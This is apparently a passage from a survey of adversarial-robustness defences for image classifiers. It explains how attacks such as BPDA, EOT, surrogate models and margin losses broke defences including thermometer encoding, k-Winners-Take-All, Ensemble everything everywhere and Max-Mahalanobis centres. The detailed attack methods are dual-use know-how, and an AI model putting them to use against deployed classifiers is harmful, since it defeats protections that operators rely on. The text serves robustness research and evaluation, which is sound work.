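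Brendel and Bethge used these gradients to build adversarial images and tested them on the unmodified network, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%. In a second network, with a different type of hidden unit, the softmax had saturated. Scaling down its final layer reduced accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. They describe the reduction in gain as modest, although their plot shows zero gradients appearing once the gain exceeds a thousandth of its original value. They worked from their own reconstruction, without the original code, so they did not claim that the original networks would fail in the same way.

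### Seven of nine defences at one conference

The attacks on distilled and saturated networks each exploited a fault in one defence. To find out how common such faults were, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and that they broke six of those completely and one partly.

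Their main tool for missing derivatives was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence first cleans the image with a function d that has no useful derivative, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Run the image forward through the complete defence, including d.
2. Backpropagate from the loss through the classifier, as far as the cleaned image d(x).
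3. At d, use the derivative of a smooth function that behaves similarly.
4. Change the pixels according to the resulting gradient, and repeat.

A cleaning function should return almost the same image, so the attacker can usually replace it with the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The gradient at the cleaned image then serves as the gradient at the original one:

∇ₓL(d(x)) ≈ ∇L evaluated at d(x)

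For thermometer encoding with l levels, the attack replaces the digit with threshold k/l by min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which has slope 1 once x is above the threshold. With ten levels and a colour value of x = 0.68, the six digits that are already 1 have a derivative of 1, and the other four have a derivative of 0. The gradient is therefore only approximate, and the attack may need more steps than usual.

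The attacker replaces d with the smooth function only on the backward pass. If the smooth function also replaces d on the forward pass, the attack is aimed at a different model. Replacing d on both passes did not work at all against PixelDefend, and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding than replacing it only on the backward pass.

Athalye and colleagues attacked random defences with EOT, which averages the gradient over many random draws at each step. One defence resized each ImageNet picture to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and placed it at random in a frame of 331 pixels. Its proposers tested attacks on a small fixed set of these patterns, and the strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack on a much larger set computationally impossible. The attacker does not have to try all of the roughly 12,500 patterns, because a fresh random sample at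 each step gives a good estimate of the average gradient and prevents the attack from overfitting to a few patterns. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image was misclassified in all ten runs.

The table shows the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, each without added adversarial training. The distance measures and limits differ between rows, so the table does not rank the defences.

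| Defence | What it does | Data | How the attackers got past it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Replaces colour values with rows of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or reassembles the image | ImageNet | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distances to neighbours | CIFAR-10 | Confident examples made on the undefended classifier | 5% |
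| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | CIFAR-10 | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | ImageNet | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image to a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST | BPDA | 55% |

The original evaluations reported accuracy under attack of 50% for thermometer encoding, 46% for PixelDefend and over 60% for the best input transformations. The researchers who proposed local intrinsic dimensionality had argued that it was hard to evade, but they told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence.

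Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy under attack because it searches imperfectly for the closest image its generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues first found adversarial examples among the images this model can produce. A perfect version of the defence would return these images unchanged and misclassify them, but the real version searches by gradient descent and often returns a different image. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

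Two defences were as robust as claimed, and both used adversarial training. Combining it with a masking defence could reduce robustness. A network with thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80%, but it had learned to resist only the weak attack its designers had created for training. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50% at the same perturbation limit.

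### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

By 2020, almost every new defence came with a test against an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018. To find out whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three major conferences, chosen for variety. They reduced the accuracy of every one well below the published figure.

For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down reasons the original evaluation might have failed, and tried the simplest attack that addressed those reasons. They added complexity only when that attack failed. They also report their failed attempts, because earlier work had shown only the final attack and not how it was found. They contacted the proposers of all thirteen defences, and all who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked.

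No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, but the same advice recurred. An attacker should include the whole defence in the attack where possible, and otherwise target the part that matters. The loss should be easy to optimise, and a higher value should always mean a stronger attack. If gradient descent fails, another search method may succeed with the same loss. Defenders who add adversarial training need to train against a strong attack, as thermometer encoding had shown.

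A detector called *The Odds are Odd* shows that the choice of loss matters as much as the gradient. It adds noise to an input and raises an alarm if the logits change in an unusual way. *The Odds are Odd* claimed a 71.4% detection rate for attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and its evaluation had already tried EOT. The detector catches PGD examples because their confidence is abnormally high, and it catches examples from minimum-perturbation attacks because they lie so close to the boundary that noise changes their label. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that made an input's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. The classifier was always wrong on the resulting images, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When they averaged this loss over the noise with EOT, the detector caught none.

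### k-Winners-Take-All

k-Winners-Take-All masked gradients on purpose, unlike most of the defences in the 2020 study, which did so by accident or not at all. In each layer, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer produces 0.9, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.1, and k is 2. It passes on 0.9 and 0.50. If a tiny change to the image raises 0.49 to 0.51, that value takes second place, so the third output jumps from 0 to 0.51 and the second drops from 0.50 to 0. Between jumps the gradient is correct, but it doesn't show where the next jump is or what effect it will have.

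On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the proposers reported 13.1% accuracy for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. They ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They also tried adversarial examples made on an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box test, but they did not try any attack that queries the model for its scores or labels. Tramèr and colleagues disagree that transfer is the strongest black-box test, because in their experience transferred examples typically succeed less than half of the time and so cannot usually disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

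Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD with 400 steps. The loss fluctuated erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. When they plotted the margin along a random direction, it jumped between flat stretches even though the plot covered only a 0.1% change to the input. They concluded that the attacker has to look at a wider area. At each step, their final attack used 20,000 random perturbations δ, in pairs of opposite sign, with a standard deviation equal to ε.

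The formula they print averages the gradients at these points. Their text, however, describes estimating the gradient from differences in the loss, which would normally look like this for M points with standard deviation σ:

g = 1/(Mσ²) · Σ δ [L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)], with the sum over all M/2 pairs

If the loss were a staircase function, its gradient would be zero on every step, and so would the average of the gradients. The losses at x + δ and x − δ would still differ whenever the two points lay on different steps, and the attacker could use that difference to find which direction increases the loss.

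After 100 attack steps, accuracy was 0% for the k-Winners-Take-All network with ordinary training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone preserves far more accuracy, so adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all of its protection. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the chaotic jumps may even create new adversarial examples in regions where the original network was confidently right.

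### Super-fitting

Two years later, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) presented saturation itself as a defence in *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting*. They trained a small network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for up to 30,000 epochs, far more than usual. The logits of the wrong classes became so low that the softmax gave them a probability of zero, and the cross-entropy gradient disappeared. Yang and colleagues call this state super-fitting and argue that it resists every white-box attack based on cross-entropy, including future ones.

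To reach this state faster, they add a term to the training loss, the highest wrong logit minus the true logit, which brings a network there in 500 to 3,000 iterations. On 1,280 test images at ε = 8/255, their small network's accuracy was 87.32% without an attack, 86.56% under PGD, 84.33% under APGD and 78.59% under Adaptive Auto Attack. In a separate test, its accuracy was 89.05% both without an attack and under FGSM, as one would expect if the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the image unchanged.

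All of these attacks maximised cross-entropy. Adaptive Auto Attack normally uses a margin loss, but Yang and colleagues replaced it with cross-entropy. The modified attack, which was the most effective, still chose its starting point by following the gradient of a random combination of logits.

According to the analysis in the earlier sections, the defence's protection should depend on that choice of loss. If the attacker uses the margin as the loss, a saturated softmax no longer matters. The attacker can take this loss from the defence itself, since Yang and colleagues add the same term to their training loss. Dividing the logits by a temperature should also restore the gradient, as it did for distillation.

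Even the claim about cross-entropy is too broad, because the proof assumes that the attacker uses the true label. A targeted attack based on cross-entropy should have a usable gradient here, as it does against distillation.

How far accuracy would fall has to be measured, because the feature extractor might also mask gradients. But the theory gives no reason to expect real robustness, since larger logits alone do not move the decision boundary.

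### Ensemble everything everywhere

Saturation is easy to diagnose. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that was harder to judge, because it had several features that usually go with real robustness. The defence makes four copies of the image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, scales them back up, and adds noise, small shifts and random changes of contrast and colour. A network classifies the copies together. Several of its layers make their own predictions, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the final output often leaves the earlier layers' predictions correct.

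They combine these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which works in three steps:

1. For each layer, subtract its highest logit from all its logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any layer gives it.
3. Take the k-th highest value for each class as its final score. (In the released code, k is 3.)

The idea comes from Vickrey auctions, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Using the k-th highest value across layers prevents one badly fooled layer from deciding the outcome by being very confident. The layer that supplies this value also changes as the attacker raises the logits, which was intended to force the attacker to keep changing targets.

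The reported accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and 78% and 51% with it, which would have been records. People could also recognise the class in images optimised to make the model predict it. Other researchers had seen this in robust models, so it suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found the spiky loss surface described earlier. Averaging over the random draws removed the large spikes but left small ones. Even with the randomness switched off, the surface had a pronounced local minimum where a gradient attack could get stuck. They trained the defence with the released code, which gives slightly lower figures than the original paper's larger models, and improved their attack in stages.

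| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a surrogate that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more random draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The biggest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from the surrogate, the defended network with a plain average in place of CrossMax. Examples built on the surrogate worked better against the full defence than examples built on the full defence itself. They should have failed if CrossMax made the network robust, so CrossMax had been masking the gradient. The second team used a similar surrogate and also let the perturbation reach three times the limit early in the search, then reduced it to the permitted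 size.

The figures come from 100 test images, so sampling error alone is about three percentage points. The defence may retain some robustness, but much less than its proposers claimed.

Zhang and colleagues had first reported almost no robustness because of the bug mentioned earlier. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced it to the way the attack ran in rounds. Each round stayed within 8/255 of its starting image, but that image was the output of the previous round. The perturbation therefore grew to about 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four, and it could have reached 160/255 after all 20. In his own test, which limited the perturbation correctly and used a stronger model, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, which is higher than Zhang and colleagues' 13.6%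 but far below the original 48%.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count, because they change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, and most people chose the same wrong label as the model, such as "road" for a house. Two images and a restricted choice of answers are little evidence that this is common. If it were, the objection would be serious, because a perturbation limit makes sense only while the right answer stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found that some perturbations from the corrected attack resembled the new class and others did not.

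The attack that broke the defence used only known techniques, carefully combined. Researchers who tested defences for language models in 2025 and 2026 likewise found that attacks adapted to a defence can succeed where fixed ones fail.

### Whether masking raises the attacker's cost

A defender could still argue that masking at least increases the computation an attack needs, and some figures support this. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All evaluated the network about two million times per image. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. DeepFool, a faster gradient attack, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

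Other masking defences took almost no extra work to break once someone had understood them. Dividing the logits by T adds one operation, and BPDA often just means leaving out a step.

Under a white-box threat model, it is a weak argument that masking slows attacks down, because the attacker has a copy of the model and can run it for as long as necessary. Athalye and colleagues reject any artificial limit on the attacker's computing power, and point out that a defence is not more robust just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

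The number of queries matters more when the attacker is targeting a live system that charges for them or limits them. At 1,000 queries a day, 1.2 million would take more than three years. But Brendel and colleagues note that the Boundary Attack needs far fewer queries if the attacker only wants a change that people will not notice. They also used it successfully on two commercial image-recognition services, although most of the perturbations were much larger than those on ImageNet networks.

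Hiding the gradient does not stop attacks that never use the defended network's gradient. The Boundary Attack uses only the network's predicted labels, and it worked on distilled networks with perturbations only somewhat larger than on ordinary ones. An attacker can also build adversarial examples on an undefended network and transfer them to the defended one. This worked against distillation too, and the search for examples requires no queries to the defended network.

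The reply is therefore convincing only if the defence also makes queries less informative, the system limits how many an attacker can make, and no good surrogate is available. Random changes inside the model, for example, hamper attackers who estimate gradients from its scores. Secrecy can also help. The proposers of image quilting, one of the input transformations in the 2018 study, suggested that it may be stronger if the attacker does not know exactly how it reassembles the image, but this protection ends once the attacker finds out. A defender who relies on making attacks harder should state what the attacker knows and how many queries an attack takes, since robust accuracy measures neither.

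## What happened to defences built on class means

One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020 assigns each input to the class with the nearest centre. An attacker can score the classes by squared distance, and the differences between these scores are linear, as described earlier. The attack therefore shows how robust such a classifier can be when an attacker uses these scores.

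### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

Pang and colleagues proposed this defence in the same paper as the identity between linear layers and nearest-centre rules. They choose the class centres before training and never move them. All centres have the same length C, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Two centres form the ends of a line segment, three an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. With K classes, the squared distance between any two centres is 2C²K/(K − 1). For ten classes and C = 10, the value they used, the squared distance is 222, so the centres are 14.9 apart.

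Training minimises the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, which contains no softmax:

MMC = ½‖z − μₜ‖²

Pang and colleagues started from a theory that a robust classifier needs more training data than an accurate one. They wanted to use the existing data better by packing the features of each class closely together. Cross-entropy lets the features spread out. In their analysis, it also splits the training images into groups by their true class and the wrong class that scores highest. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, so a group contains fewer than two images on average. The MMC loss gathers the features of all the images in a class, about 1,300, around one point.

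The center loss, an older method, pulls features towards class averages that move during training. If it is used alone, the features and the averages can shrink to zero together, so it also needs cross-entropy. This collapse cannot happen when the centres are fixed.

Pang and colleagues say they square the distance to give outliers more weight, so that adversarial training concentrates on adversarial examples, which resemble outliers in feature space. They do not mention that squaring also gives an attacker better gradients.

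### The original tests

Pang and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defence by replacing cross-entropy with the MMC loss. Their untargeted PGD attack maximises this loss, which pushes the features away from the centre of the correct class. Their targeted attack minimises it for a chosen wrong class, which pulls the features towards that class's centre. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD. The two adversarially trained networks were trained on targeted attacks.

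| Training | No attack | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | at most 1% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| MMC with random centres | 92.3% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 11.6% |
| MMC | 92.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 83.7% | 69.8% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Adversarial training, MMC | 83.0% | 67.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% |

An accuracy of 24.8% without adversarial training would be a real gain, and Pang and colleagues had some grounds for trusting it. Running PGD for 100 or 200 steps did not lower it further. They also used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at randomly perturbed copies of the image. Ten steps of SPSA left 57.0% accuracy with 128 copies per estimate and 37.0% with 8,192 copies, which is close to the 36.0% left by ten steps of PGD. They took this agreement as evidence against gradient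 masking.

The agreement between SPSA and PGD suggests that backpropagation computed the right gradient for this loss. But both attacks optimised the same loss, so a weakness in it would affect both, and extra steps would not fix it. The untargeted loss has such a weakness because it uses only the distance to the true class's centre. Its gradient is zero at that centre, which is exactly where MMC training moves the features.

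In the paper, doubling the perturbation limit lowered accuracy under the untargeted attack by only 7 points for the MMC network and 8 for its adversarially trained version, compared with 32 for adversarial training with cross-entropy. The two small drops also look suspicious, because an attack whose success grows this slowly may be missing adversarial examples.

The other result comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack, for which Pang and colleagues used the loss with a constant gradient in feature space, the difference between two squared distances. The untargeted perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 0.07 for the ordinary network, 0.17 for the MMC network and at least 0.63 for adversarially trained networks. By this measure the MMC network was much closer to the ordinary network than to the adversarially trained ones, although Euclidean results do not translate directly into accuracy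 under an ℓ∞ limit.

### How the MMC defence was broken

Pang and colleagues devote a section and an appendix to adaptive attacks on their defence, so Tramèr and colleagues are wrong to write that it came without such an analysis. Their attack on the defence is still sound. They started from the hypothesis that attacks using cross-entropy may be poorly suited to a model trained with a new loss.

They first looked at the logits and found the highest near 0 and the others near −200. (They write the logits as plain distances, but the centres are only 14.9 apart, so values near −200 fit squared distances.) A softmax over such logits is completely saturated in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing the logits by a large constant, which had been enough to break defensive distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%.

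The geometry of the centres may explain why this helped so little. They are arranged like the ten means in the earlier example, so for features at their own class's centre, the cross-entropy gradient points to the origin. The origin is 10 away, farther than the boundary with each other class, which is 7.45 away. Dividing the logits makes the gradient nonzero again but doesn't correct its direction.

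Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance to a wrong class's centre,

‖z − μⱼ‖²

for each wrong class j in turn. At the true class's centre, the gradient of this loss is 2(μₜ − μⱼ), which is exactly the gradient of the score difference. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to under 0.5% at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. Their account names no optimiser and no number of steps for this attack. They leave it as an exercise whether PGD with the margin loss would do as well.

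Pang and colleagues had used the same loss, apart from the factor ½, in their targeted attack, which reduced accuracy to 26.6%. Much of the difference is probably due to the number of targets, because they describe an attack on one target class and the study tried all nine. If each target left 26.6% of the images intact, independently of the others, nine targets would leave fewer than one image in 100,000. In practice the results are not independent, because some images resist every target, but a single target is still a weak test. In the table above, the adversarially trained network with cross-entropy kept 69.8% accuracy under the targeted attack and 47.8% under the untargeted one. The study may also have used more steps or restarts.

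A poorly chosen attack objective therefore explains the gap better than masking by the network. The cross-entropy gradient was masked because the softmax had saturated, but the feature extractor still passed on a usable gradient. Once attackers aimed it at the right points, almost no robustness remained. This result probably applies to the version without adversarial training, since the study started from 24%.

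### Pushing the classes apart

Unlike the MMC loss, which replaces cross-entropy, the prototype conformity loss is added to it. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Mustafa and colleagues, attributes adversarial examples to how close together the classes lie in feature space. The added loss forces the features of each class into their own convex region, as far as possible from the others. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) classifies the method as "hidden space restriction" and notes that it also applies to intermediate features.

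The argument for moving the classes apart starts with the set of outputs that an attacker can reach from one image within the perturbation limit. The attacker's task is easier if the sets for images of different classes overlap. If each set extends at most λ from its centre, two sets whose centres are more than 2λ apart cannot overlap, so separating the classes seems helpful.

But λ also depends on the network. Doubling all of a network's features doubles both the distance between the classes and λ, so an attacker needs the same perturbation as before. Separating the features of unaltered images does not limit how far a small change to an image can move its features. The MMC network's centres were spread as widely as their length allowed, and attackers still moved almost every image across a boundary.

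*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023) states that the prototype conformity defence resists white-box attacks less well than black-box attacks because it does not use gradient masking. This difference is normal for a model with usable gradients, but it does not show how robust the defence is, because white-box attacks should also be stronger than black-box attacks on an undefended network.

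### A distance rule on adversarially trained networks

The defences described so far change how the features are trained. Wang instead changes the final step of networks that other researchers have already trained adversarially. These networks are a better test than the normally trained ResNet-34 mentioned earlier because they already have some robustness, which the change could reduce.

The results for a simple distance rule are mixed. On CIFAR-100, replacing the linear layer of one network with plain distances improved its accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy by 4.6%, but this result again rests on a single attack. On ImageNet, at ε = 4/255, the same replacement lowered the robust accuracy of a large transformer from 58.3% to 55.1%. Wang attributes the drop to the difficulty of telling 1,000 classes apart by distance. Lower accuracy on unaltered images, which fell from 78.5% to 76.5%,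 explains only part of the drop, because the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack also fell, from 74% to 72%. These figures do not support the claim that the distance rule is inherently robust.

Wang also tried using only the temporary class means, which come from the linear layer's labels for the current batch. This version appeared robust, but Wang calls this an artefact of its dependence on those labels. For example, if an image is the only one in its batch with a certain predicted label, the temporary mean of that class is the image's own features. Its distance to the mean is zero, so it keeps the linear layer's label. The score of the winning class is then always zero and has no useful gradient, but an attacker can still fool the whole classifier by fooling the linear layer.

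The final method is the hybrid of temporary and stored means described earlier. The stored means are running averages over the training data, computed with the correct labels. A small trained linear function, the mixer, merges the two kinds into one mean per class, and each class's score is the negative plain distance to its merged mean. Wang trained the new parts on adversarial examples for one pass over CIFAR-10 and two over each of the other datasets. The table shows what each part contributed for the ImageNet transformer.

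| Final step | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear layer | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Plain distance rule | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| Full hybrid method | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| Hybrid without the stable means | 78.4% | 58.4% |
| Hybrid without the mixer | 78.2% | 58.8% |
| Hybrid with inner products instead of distances | 73.1% | 55.3% |

On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the full method raised the robust accuracy of four networks from 67.7% to 69.8%, from 71.3% to 72.9%, from 58.0% to 63.6% and from 74.1% to 76.4%. It lowered their ordinary accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points. On CIFAR-100, it raised the robust accuracy of three networks by 0.4 to 1.8 points. In every case, most of the robustness came from the adversarially trained feature extractor.

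The temporary means jump suddenly, which obfuscates the gradients, so Wang builds adversarial examples on two surrogates and tests them on the real classifier. One surrogate is the original linear layer, and the other is the hybrid with softmax probabilities in place of the predicted labels, which makes the means change smoothly. The Square attack runs on the hybrid itself.

This is a serious attempt at an adaptive test, but the gains are only about two points, so small errors matter. Wang used 40 attack steps instead of 100, left out FAB and tested on a quarter of the CIFAR images. Wang estimates that the shorter attack raises the scores by about half a point, but considers the comparison fair because the settings were the same for every model. A short attack could still favour a discontinuous classifier, which is harder to search than a smooth one.

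Wang also defines the final figure as the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. Taken literally, this can give a higher figure than Croce and Hein's image-by-image count, because different attacks can succeed on different images. For example, two attacks might each leave 60% accuracy while only 57% of the images are classified correctly under both.

The temporary means also make an image's label depend on the other images in its batch, so the same altered picture may fool the classifier in one batch and not in another. With 1,000 classes and the batch size of 64 that Wang used in training, at least 936 classes have no image from which to compute a temporary mean. An attacker who can submit several images at once could also choose them to shift the means. Robust accuracy is usually defined for classifiers whose label depends only on the input, so a test of this method should state how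 the batches are made up and allow the attacker to alter more than one image in a batch.

### Feature paths

One of Wang's two surrogates is an attack on the linear layer. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses only this attack in its evaluation. Sun and colleagues compute class centres at the output of every block of a trained network. For a test image, they measure the cosine similarity between its features and each class's centre at each of these layers, and call the result a feature path.

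They observed that an adversarial example usually starts close to the centres of its true class and moves towards a wrong class in the later layers. Their method adds up the image's similarity to each class's centres over the earlier layers. If no class's total reaches 0.6855, it treats the image as adversarial and takes a vote among layers 2, 3 and 4, with each layer voting for the class whose centre is most similar. Otherwise it keeps the network's ordinary label.

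On CIFAR-10, this gave a ResNet-20 an accuracy of 82.77% on unaltered images and 44.17% on adversarial ones, compared with 92.03% and 4.91% for the network alone. A ResNet-18 reached 80.01% and 46.1%. Adversarial training of the ResNet-20 gave 77.64% and 52.94%. Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks have inherent robustness.

The attack does not support that conclusion. It ran APGD for 20 steps at ε = 8/255 to maximise the cross-entropy of the original network, and its loss did not include the layer centres, the threshold or the vote. The 44.17% is the accuracy of the feature-path rule on examples made to fool a different classifier. An attacker who only needs to change the final output has no reason to disturb the earlier layers, so those layers can easily remain correct. Fort and Lakshminarayanan made the same observation, and adapted attacks removed most of the robustness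 reported for their defence.

Sun and colleagues also chose the threshold and the voting layers by how well they handled adversarial examples from this attack. This gave the method a form of prior information about the attack, although they write that it uses none.

An adaptive attack would be easy to write down. The cosine similarities are differentiable, so the attacker can increase the similarity to a wrong class's centres at layers 2, 3 and 4 and reduce the similarity to the true class's centres. The attacker could also keep the total similarity above the threshold, so that the image counts as clean, while making the network's ordinary label wrong. Tramèr and colleagues broke the detector *The Odds are Odd* in a similar way, by matching the logits of an ordinary image from another class. Until someone runs such an attack, 44.17% is only an upper bound, and the true figure may be far lower.

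### Guarantees for nearest-prototype classifiers

The exact calculations in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* need no attack. They apply to classifiers that compare an input x directly with stored prototypes. Let wₜ be the nearest prototype of the true class and wⱼ a prototype of another class. As with class means, the distance from x to the boundary between them is the score difference divided by the length of its gradient:

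r = (‖x − wⱼ‖² − ‖x − wₜ‖²) / (2‖wₜ − wⱼ‖₂)

For an ℓ∞ limit, the sum of the absolute entries of wₜ − wⱼ takes the place of its Euclidean length in the denominator.

An older and simpler bound uses only the triangle inequality. Moving the input by r can increase its distance to wₜ by at most r and reduce its distance to wⱼ by at most r, so the label cannot change while r is less than half the difference between the two distances. For the point (5, 1) with prototypes (6, 0) and (−6, 0), the exact distance to the decision boundary is 5, and the simpler bound is (√122 − √2)/2, or about 4.8. The simpler bound is smaller, but it works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

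The calculation is harder when classes have several prototypes, because an input can cross the boundary between wₜ and wⱼ and keep its label if another prototype of the true class is now the nearest. The exact method finds the point closest to the input that is at least as near to wⱼ as to every prototype of the true class, and repeats this for each prototype of a wrong class. If the classifier uses Euclidean distance, each search is a standard optimisation problem with an efficient solution method. For some other combinations of distance and perturbation measure, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The search can also exclude points with pixel values outside 0 to 1, which sometimes gives a larger guarantee.

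On MNIST, the resulting classifier had better robustness guarantees in Euclidean distance than neural networks. On CIFAR-10, classifiers that compare pixels are not competitive, so the paper used LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity computed from the features of a fixed neural network. The proven robust accuracy was higher than the accuracy an earlier study had measured for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 under attack. Both figures are for attacks limited by LPIPS distance, so they do not give a guarantee for a limit such as 8/255 on the change to each pixel value.

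### From features back to pixels

When the classifier compares learned features, the same calculation gives a distance in feature space. Dividing that distance, r, by L, the most that the feature extractor can stretch any distance, gives a guarantee for the input, as in the earlier tanh example. An extractor with such a limit is called L-Lipschitz. Write z and z′ for the features of the original input x and an altered input x′. If ‖x′ − x‖ < r/L, then

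‖z′ − z‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ < r

so the altered features cannot have reached the boundary and the label is unchanged. Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, prove this for any prototype classifier on top of a deep network. They admit that the theorem is somewhat trivial.

The MMC network shows how demanding the condition is. Features that lie exactly on their class centre are 7.45 from the nearest boundary. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows a perturbation of Euclidean length up to 1.74, so L must be below about 4.3 to guarantee that the label stays the same. The attack succeeded on more than 99.5% of images, so for nearly every image with features close to their centre, the extractor must have stretched some perturbations by a factor of more than about 4.3.

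Khalid and Paaßen encourage a small L during training. They add random noise to each training image to create a neighbour, then penalise the network if the features of the two images are further apart than L times the distance between the images, with L = 1. This takes less compute than adversarial training because the neighbour does not have to be an adversarial example. However, random noise rarely points in the direction that the network stretches most. Suppose an extractor multiplies changes along one direction by 10 and ignores all others. With 3,072 pixel values, so little of the noise lies along that direction that the features typically move less than a fifth as far as the image. The penalty would almost never apply, although the true L is 10.

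The penalty therefore doesn't establish the condition the theorem needs, and Khalid and Paaßen report no certified accuracy. They tested small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with one prototype per class. Accuracy without an attack was about 98% on MNIST and 70% on the other two. Under FGSM, networks combining prototypes with the Lipschitz penalty did better than networks with either alone and ordinary networks.

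FGSM is a weak test. Khalid and Paaßen raised ε as far as 6.0 on MNIST. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 is enough to turn any image grey, so a good score beyond that can only mean that the attack failed. They do not consider the problem solved, noting that changes a person could ignore still flip the label, and they suggest that stricter limits on L may be necessary.
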